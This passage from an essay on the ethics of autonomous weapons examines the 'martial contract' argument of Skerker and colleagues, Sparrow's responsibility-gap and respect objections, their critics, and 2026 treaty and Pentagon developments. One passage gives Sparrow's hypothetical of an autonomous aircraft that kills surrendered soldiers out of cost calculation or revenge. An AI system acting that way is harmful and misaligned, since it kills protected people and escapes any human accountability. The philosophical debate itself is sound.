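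To support the third verdict, they compare AWS to other fighters who are not duty-bearers. They think a soldier would be wronged if the enemy sent an army of children, trained dogs, mental patients with violent hallucinations, or sociopaths who enjoyed killing. Such fighters cannot see him as valuable, do not deliberate morally about killing him, or feel no moral tension over it. A duty-bearer can suffer over the decision. She may need a quiet moment afterwards, or feel what the philosopher Bernard Williams called agent-regret, the distress of someone who has caused harm without being at fault. She need not feel this every time, and the authors accept that an experienced soldier may kill without much emotion.

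These comparisons are only partly helpful. Sending children into battle is a terrible thing to do to the children, and dogs and hallucinating patients would attack the wrong people. To isolate the wrong at issue, we would have to imagine dogs so well trained that they never touched a civilian or anyone who had surrendered. It is then much less obvious that a soldier killed by such a dog has a complaint that a soldier killed by a shell lacks.

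The argument also extends to civilians. Few wars can be fought without killing some bystanders, so civilians who want an army to protect them have to accept that foreign soldiers will put their lives at similar risk. They can therefore be modelled as giving up a claim against accidental death in attacks that respect proportionality, but only to people who value human life and will make the calculation with suitable reluctance. Suppose a human officer and an autonomous weapon both calculate that an attack justifies two civilian deaths, and carry it out in the same way. Skerker and colleagues say that their actions are different, and that only the weapon's victims are wronged.

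### Sparrow on blame and respect

The authors also claim that the martial contract explains what was right in two earlier objections by Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University.

The first concerns blame. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine has made no error. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or it wanted revenge for robot comrades. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge, but here it is hard to find anyone to accuse:

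- **The programmers** may have warned buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. If it learns from experience, they also cannot predict or control what it will choose. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for the conduct of children who have left home.
- **The commanding officer** resembles a gunner, who answers for shells that land off target. But the more the machine really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish her for its choices.
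- **The machine** could only be responsible if we could punish it, and punishment requires suffering of a kind that might move us to pity. A machine that could suffer like that would be a moral person, and sending it to war would no longer spare anyone.

Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, where a machine does harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. Sparrow compares using such machines to using child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to be held responsible for them. He thinks a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, and that killing without meeting this condition means treating the enemy "like vermin".

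Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, replies that our moral understanding of war is enough to settle who is to blame for any wrongful killing by these weapons. Purves and Jenkins had replied differently, asking why it should matter that nobody would be to blame for an AWS's mistakes if it never makes any. Their reply is only partly fair to Sparrow, who also wants someone to answer for lawful killings and thinks a dead soldier's relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. But his main example is an atrocity, and it is harder to say what goes wrong when nobody is to blame for a permissible killing.

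Sparrow's second objection draws on *War and Massacre*, a Vietnam War essay in which Nagel (1972) tried to explain why some acts of war are wrong even when they would save lives overall. He argued that hostility is a relation between persons, and that an attack must be a response to something about the person attacked. If a taxi driver overcharges you, you can argue about the fare, but you should not mock his accent or flatten his tyres. Similarly, a soldier can machine-gun a man who is throwing grenades at him and still treat him as a human being, but not if he shoots the man's wife and children to distract him. Nagel also condemned flamethrowers and napalm because they injure far beyond what is needed to stop a combatant, and so attack the man as well as the soldier.

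Sparrow applied this to robots in 2016. If the machine decides whom to kill, nobody stands in the relation that Nagel requires. In *Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems and Respect in Warfare* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2016), he explains that he had also come to worry about the simpler case in which we would still say that the commander did the killing. There is a relation between killer and killed in that case, but he thinks it is one of disrespect, because of the attitude we express toward people by sending robots to kill them. He accepts that this meaning is partly conventional and could change. People once widely considered submarine warfare profoundly unethical, and the objection faded.

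Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, answered that the difference between AWS and accepted weapons is "illusory". They added that if an army could permissibly send soldiers, but expected AWS to kill fewer civilians, sending AWS would be compatible with respect. Nagel had objected to armies that attack an enemy through the ordinary lives of his countrymen, and a weapon that spared every civilian would avoid this.

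In their 2020 paper, Skerker and colleagues report Sparrow's reply that it is a mistake to look only at the civilians spared. Sparrow holds that some weapons are *mala in se*, or evil in themselves, and he counts AWS among them because they fail to acknowledge the humanity of the people they target. In *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016), he suggests that using such a weapon is "a moral tragedy even if it saves lives". Skerker and colleagues disagree, pointing out that an AWS need not be cruel to its victims as poison gas and napalm are.

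Sparrow had anticipated something like this, arguing in the rejoinder that suffering cannot be what distinguishes forbidden weapons, since accepted weapons also cause a great deal of it. The mutilation of enemy corpses also counts against the 2020 paper on this point, because it is a war crime even though the dead cannot feel it.

Their second complaint is that Sparrow may have missed the point of Nagel's essay. They read Nagel as concerned with the person attacked, who is treated with respect if he is targeted for something he chose to do, such as becoming a combatant. An AWS that can tell combatants from civilians could meet that condition. This reading captures part of the essay, but Nagel also says that an attack should "manifest an attitude" to its victim, and he contrasts this with a "purely bureaucratic operation". Those remarks are about the attacker and give Sparrow some support.

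### What the martial contract adds

The contract changes the argument about respect by changing who counts as a legitimate target. Jenkins and Purves had defended AWS on the ground that better aim means fewer wrongful deaths. In their paper with Skerker, they conclude that "All AWS targets are illegitimate targets", because no soldier has given a machine permission to attack him. Better aim then cannot remove the disrespect, and an AWS differs from a missile in this respect, which Jenkins and Purves had denied in 2016.

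This version has an advantage over Sparrow's. His claim that killer robots express contempt would be much weaker if the public got used to them. The contract depends on what a machine can understand, which public feeling doesn't affect.

The contract gives less support to the argument about blame. Skerker and colleagues reason that if nobody can be held accountable for a soldier's death, then whatever killed him was not a duty-bearer, so he had not ceded to it his right not to be killed, and the killing violated that right. This explains why a flawless machine would still be objectionable. But it treats the lack of anyone to blame as a symptom of the problem, whereas Sparrow thought it was the problem itself. It also makes it easier to find someone to blame, since the wounded corporal is entitled to resent the officer who sent the machine. She may not be responsible for the machine selecting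 him in particular, but if Skerker and colleagues are right, she is responsible for breaking the terms on which he agreed to fight.

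## Does Skerker's argument withstand objections, and does it support a ban?

The officer who launches an AWS breaks the martial contract only if the machine, rather than the officer, targets the corporal. A referee for the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* doubted that this could be true of any machine. Skerker and colleagues answer the referee in their paper and one earlier critic in a footnote. Other philosophers have published few direct replies. Dean (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect*, cites the paper only in a list of works that mostly modify or reinforce familiar positions. Some harder questions, such as whether soldiers might prefer more accurate machines, have had little discussion.

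### Tool or moral agent?

The referee objects that nobody breaches the contract, whether or not an AWS can follow the moral rules of war. If it cannot follow them, it is not an agent, and the officer kills the corporal with it just as the rifleman kills him with a rifle. If it can, it presumably has whatever moral agency requires, since to judge whether a target is worth the lives of bystanders it would have to appreciate what those lives are worth. The corporal could then cede his right to the machine itself.

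Skerker and colleagues accept the first half. This is a large concession because it covers a drone that compares camera images with a library of vehicles, and probably most of the autonomous weapons that armies have now. An officer who uses such a weapon carelessly may be reckless, but she has not transferred her permission to anything.

They reply to the second half that following the rules takes several abilities, only some of which involve moral agency. They rely on the 2015 distinction between mistakes about the facts, failures of execution and errors of moral judgment. Suppose a human unit breaks the rules a hundred times in a campaign: sixty times because someone misread the scene, thirty because someone was too slow or too tired, and ten because someone made a bad moral judgment. A machine that made thirty bad moral judgments but only five mistakes of each other kind would break the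 rules forty times, so it would behave much better than the soldiers despite being worse at moral judgment.

This does show that good conduct doesn't prove moral agency. But the authors also need the machine to be enough of an agent that the officer is no longer the one doing the targeting, and the distinction between mistakes doesn't help with that. A guided missile that corrects for wind makes fewer errors of execution than a shell, and nobody thinks this makes it an agent. On this point the authors only "propose" that using such a machine could count as outsourcing the killing.

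Together, their two answers also have the odd implication that a crude AWS does not violate the corporal's rights but a better one does. An army that wanted to honour the martial contract would therefore have a reason to keep its machines crude.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that engineers should aim for military robots that are sensitive to moral considerations and respond to human criticism and blame. It also argues that such robots will one day be possible, even though they feel no pain. These robots would be harder for Skerker and colleagues to object to, because they would behave well partly because of moral sensitivity and not just good sensors. Skerker and colleagues would have to fall back on their claim that understanding the value of a life requires feeling.

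### Robillard and the retired engineer

Michael Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, criticizes Sparrow and the 2015 paper for assuming that a machine could make genuine decisions without being morally responsible for them, which he thinks is incoherent. As Skerker and colleagues summarize his view, an AWS only acts on conditional orders that people programmed into it, so its designers are responsible for the deaths it causes. *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons Is Getting Wrong* (2017) is his short version for an Oxford ethics blog.

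"Incoherent" seems too strong, because some things can evidently decide without being morally responsible. A sheepdog decides which sheep to chase first, and a three-year-old decides which toy to grab, but we don't hold either of them responsible. Robillard needs to show that a weapon could never decide without being responsible.

Skerker and colleagues set this question aside because they think answering it would take a complicated technical and philosophical discussion of machine learning. They reply instead that soldiers stand in a reciprocal relationship with the people who decide to use a weapon, not with its designers. If designers were part of that relationship, a soldier under attack from an aircraft could permissibly kill an elderly, retired engineer who had helped design it thirty years earlier.

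The example does show that designers are not parties to the martial contract. But Robillard only has to say that they are responsible, and someone can be responsible for a death without becoming a legitimate target. A factory inspector who knowingly passes a faulty shell is to blame if it kills a bystander, but she is not a combatant. His main point also doesn't depend on the designers. If the machine decides nothing, the officer who launched it is the obvious person to have made the decision, and she does have the corporal's permission. Machine learning makes it harder to say that the designers gave the orders, since nobody wrote them down, but it doesn't follow that the machine gave them.

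### Would soldiers agree to face better machines?

The paper does not consider an objection based on the purpose of the contract. The contract's terms are supposed to balance an army's interests against the suffering of its enemies, and soldiers have reason to accept them partly because they benefit from doing so. Suppose a soldier who surrenders to human troops has a one in fifty chance of being shot anyway, out of panic or revenge, while one who surrenders to an AWS has a one in a thousand chance. If soldiers on both sides could settle the terms before the war, without knowing which side would have the machines, many would surely want to allow AWS.

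Skerker and colleagues would presumably say that this preference is irrelevant, because nobody can cede a right to something that cannot hold a permission. But the soldiers could give the *officer* permission to use the machine without ceding anything to the machine itself. Similarly, two companies can agree to settle a dispute by tossing a coin without granting the coin any authority. The paper's example of the tax accountant supports this point, since the only reason he may not send his client's papers to another firm is that she hasn't agreed to it.

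Some terms may be unacceptable even when everyone would gain from them, because soldiers who accepted them would be letting the enemy treat them as less than moral equals. If so, the contract must forbid killing by machine because such killing is already wrong, and the contract can't explain why it is wrong. The argument then depends on Sparrow's claim about disrespect, for which the contract was supposed to provide a stronger basis.

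Skerker and his co-authors might do better to appeal to reciprocity. If only one side has the machines, its soldiers can kill without facing much danger, and the other side has little reason to agree to that. However, the same is true of a pilot flying a drone from another continent, and their argument isn't meant to apply to human-guided weapons.

### If soldiers are not moral equals

Revisionists will reject the argument at its first step. In their view, the defending corporal has ceded nothing to the invaders, so they wrong him whether they use a rifle or a robot. The invading corporal, like the bank robber, has lost his claim against attack by threatening people unjustly. He has no permission to grant or withhold, so it makes no difference to his rights if a machine kills him.

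This leaves Skerker and colleagues' explanation of the aversion intact, since a false doctrine can still explain how people feel, just as belief in ghosts can explain why someone avoids a cemetery at night. But they also conclude that killing by AWS violates the victim's rights, and that conclusion requires the doctrine to be true. At most, they have shown that if soldiers are moral equals in the way they describe, then autonomous weapons wrong those soldiers.

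Skerker defends the first half of that conditional at book length, but the paper attributes it only to "some of the authors". The paper also builds on Seumas Miller's theory of how institutions serve collective rights. Miller holds in *War, Reciprocity and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that those who fight a just war differ morally from those who do not.

We also don't know whether the doctrine explains the aversion. Dean looks at two surveys. In 2013, 55% of respondents opposed weapons that choose targets and fire without human involvement, but they weren't asked why. In a 2021 survey for Human Rights Watch, 61% opposed them, and about two-thirds of those opposed, or roughly 40% of everyone surveyed, said that machines should not be allowed to kill. Dean considers this weak evidence of widespread revulsion.

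Researchers could test this explanation. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public opinion in nine countries, separates principled opposition from worries about results by asking people whether they agree with three statements, such as that the use of these weapons is morally unacceptable. Researchers could ask the same people whether enemy soldiers may fight on equal terms, and see if the answers correlate. They could also ask about a robot that hunts down a terrorist who poses as a civilian. He is outside the martial contract, so if people find his death as grotesque as a soldier's, their horror probably has another source.

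How much the objection weighs depends on whether it establishes a violation of rights or only explains an aversion. Dean imagines a nation at war whose religion teaches that copper contaminates the soul, and which asks its enemies not to use ammunition containing it. The enemy has some reason to agree if other bullets work just as well, but that reason is easily outweighed if copper would end the war sooner and with much less suffering. If the 2020 paper only explained why people recoil from killer robots, its case against using them would be about as strong as the case against copper, but a violation of the right to life is much more serious.

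### Conscripts

Skerker offers no argument for conscripts, who did not choose their role. This is a sizeable gap, since many armies rely on them, including both armies fighting in Ukraine. If a conscript has ceded no rights, then a rifleman who shoots him wrongs him too, and the objection is not specific to autonomous weapons.

Skerker and colleagues could probably fill the gap with the duty to support just institutions, which applies even to people who never signed up. But this duty creates a problem elsewhere in their argument, because it requires people to give up a claim if insisting on it would stop a foreign state's agents from protecting their own population. They also quote an earlier prediction that battles may become too fast for human soldiers to operate effectively. In such a war, an army without AWS might be unable to protect anyone. A soldier who insisted that only human beings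 may target him would then be keeping the enemy army from doing its duty, so by Skerker and colleagues' own principle he ought to let its officers use the machines.

They could reply that some rights are not negotiable. A suspect does not have to give up his right against torture, even if the police have no other way to solve the crime. But they would have to show that a soldier's right not to be targeted by a machine is also non-negotiable, and they don't attempt that in the paper.

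### Ten civilians or two

Skerker and colleagues "will not take a stand" on whether objections like theirs outweigh the good that AWS might do. Suppose an army with a just cause has to take a town. Infantry would wrongly kill ten civilians, and an AWS would wrongly kill two. Either would also kill thirty enemy soldiers. On their account, the infantry would wrong ten people, but the AWS would wrong thirty-two, because the thirty soldiers never gave it permission to attack them. So the option that kills fewer people violates more people's rights.

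If the objection were absolute, eight more civilians would have to die so that human beings rather than a machine could kill the thirty soldiers. This is hard to accept, because the soldiers die whichever option the commander chooses, while eight of the civilians live only if she sends the machine. The objection is more plausible as a pro tanto reason, which eight lives outweigh. It could still be decisive if the infantry would also kill only two civilians.

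Kahn (2022) reaches a similar verdict in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*. In his first case, an officer can take a vital position either with troops who she believes will violate the principle of distinction or with a highly accurate AWS. Kahn grants for the sake of argument that using the machine expresses contempt for the enemy soldiers. But he thinks failing to protect civilians violates *basic* dignity, because it damages people's ability to live self-directed lives, and that avoiding this takes priority over avoiding expressions of contempt. In a later case, the officer also has reliable troops, and Kahn thinks she should still use the AWS if it is more accurate than they are.

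Kahn does not discuss the martial contract, which would complicate his ranking. If Skerker and colleagues are right, the soldiers have suffered a violation of their right not to be killed, which is more than a minor indignity. Kahn would need to say that this violation counts for less when the victim would have died lawfully anyway.

The fact that the AWS kills two civilians does not settle the question either. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller draw on the ethics of imposing risk to argue that using killer robots can be permissible even though they will sometimes malfunction and kill the wrong people.

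Some critics doubt that comparing humans with machines is useful at all. Heller's 2023 article in the *Harvard National Security Journal* led to an exchange about whether critics of AWS idealize human soldiers. In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), a reply to these critics, Heller asks whether they reject the comparison or simply expect machines to do worse. Bo calls the comparison "problematic" at a conceptual level, while Schwarz and Renic seem to Heller to take both positions at different times. Skerker and colleagues were not part of this exchange, but their position is clearer. They grant that machines might do better than humans and say that something would still be wrong.

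### From a moral objection to a ban

Brand (2023), in *Why reciprocity prohibits autonomous weapons systems in war*, uses a similar idea to defend a categorical ban. He argues that a moral duty must bind both parties, so each must be able to imagine trading places with the other. A civilian who tells a soldier not to shoot must accept that the soldier could make the same demand if their roles were reversed. No machine can trade places with a person, because it is not concerned with its own death as people are.

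Brand answers the objection about saved lives by arguing that most unlawful deaths in war result from military strategy rather than rogue soldiers, so armies could prevent many of them by changing strategy. This may well be true, but the choice remains, because if a better strategy reduced the ten deaths to five, the AWS would still kill fewer. Brand is sympathetic to the objection and says it deserves further discussion.

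*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a post on the Blog of the APA, argues against banning the weapons but doesn't claim that using them is right all things considered. Someone could accept both this argument and Skerker's objection, because an act can wrong somebody even when there is no good case for a treaty against it, particularly if the treaty would lead to more civilian deaths.

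Any ban based on the martial contract would also have to distinguish between targets, because equipment has no rights to cede. Dean notes that fully autonomous weapons have mostly been defensive, like the American Aegis system against missiles, or have attacked equipment, like Israel's Harop, which destroys radars. The contract gives no reason to forbid shooting down an incoming missile. A crewed tank is different because destroying it kills the soldiers inside. Even a radar is a difficult case if a technician is standing next to it, since the authors think that accidental victims are also wronged when a machine has weighed the risk to them. To avoid this, an officer would have to judge the risk to bystanders herself before launching the weapon.

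*The 'Killer Robots' Are Us* casts doubt on whether policymakers could isolate what they want to ban, because the machines carry out the intentions of designers, institutions and the people who follow their plans. The martial contract does single out weapons that are capable enough to do the targeting but cannot understand duties. However, no arms inspector could check whether a weapon fits that description. The usual definition is easier to apply, but *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* points out that it also covers ordinary systems that have existed for decades.

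The bigger problem is that a treaty that followed the argument exactly would allow crude machines and forbid sophisticated ones. Campaigners have nearly the opposite worry. Before a UN conference in November 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that inaction would leave civilians dangerously exposed. That is a good reason to restrict unreliable weapons, but it gets weaker as the weapons improve. Skerker's objection would begin to apply only once they had improved. It could therefore give campaigners a reason to keep a ban on machines that attack people even after the machines had become accurate, but that is also when a ban would lead to the most deaths.

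Governments have not agreed on a ban of either kind. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, whose review conference in Geneva decided on 20 November 2026 that experts should keep drafting rules until 2028. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report, states could not agree to start negotiating a new protocol and left the experts to recommend whether the rules should be legally binding. Midway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States is meanwhile reorganizing its forces around the technology. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*, reported the defence secretary's plan for what would be the military's twelfth combatant command,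 and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported the next steps on 2 December. The Pentagon's terms are also in dispute, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.
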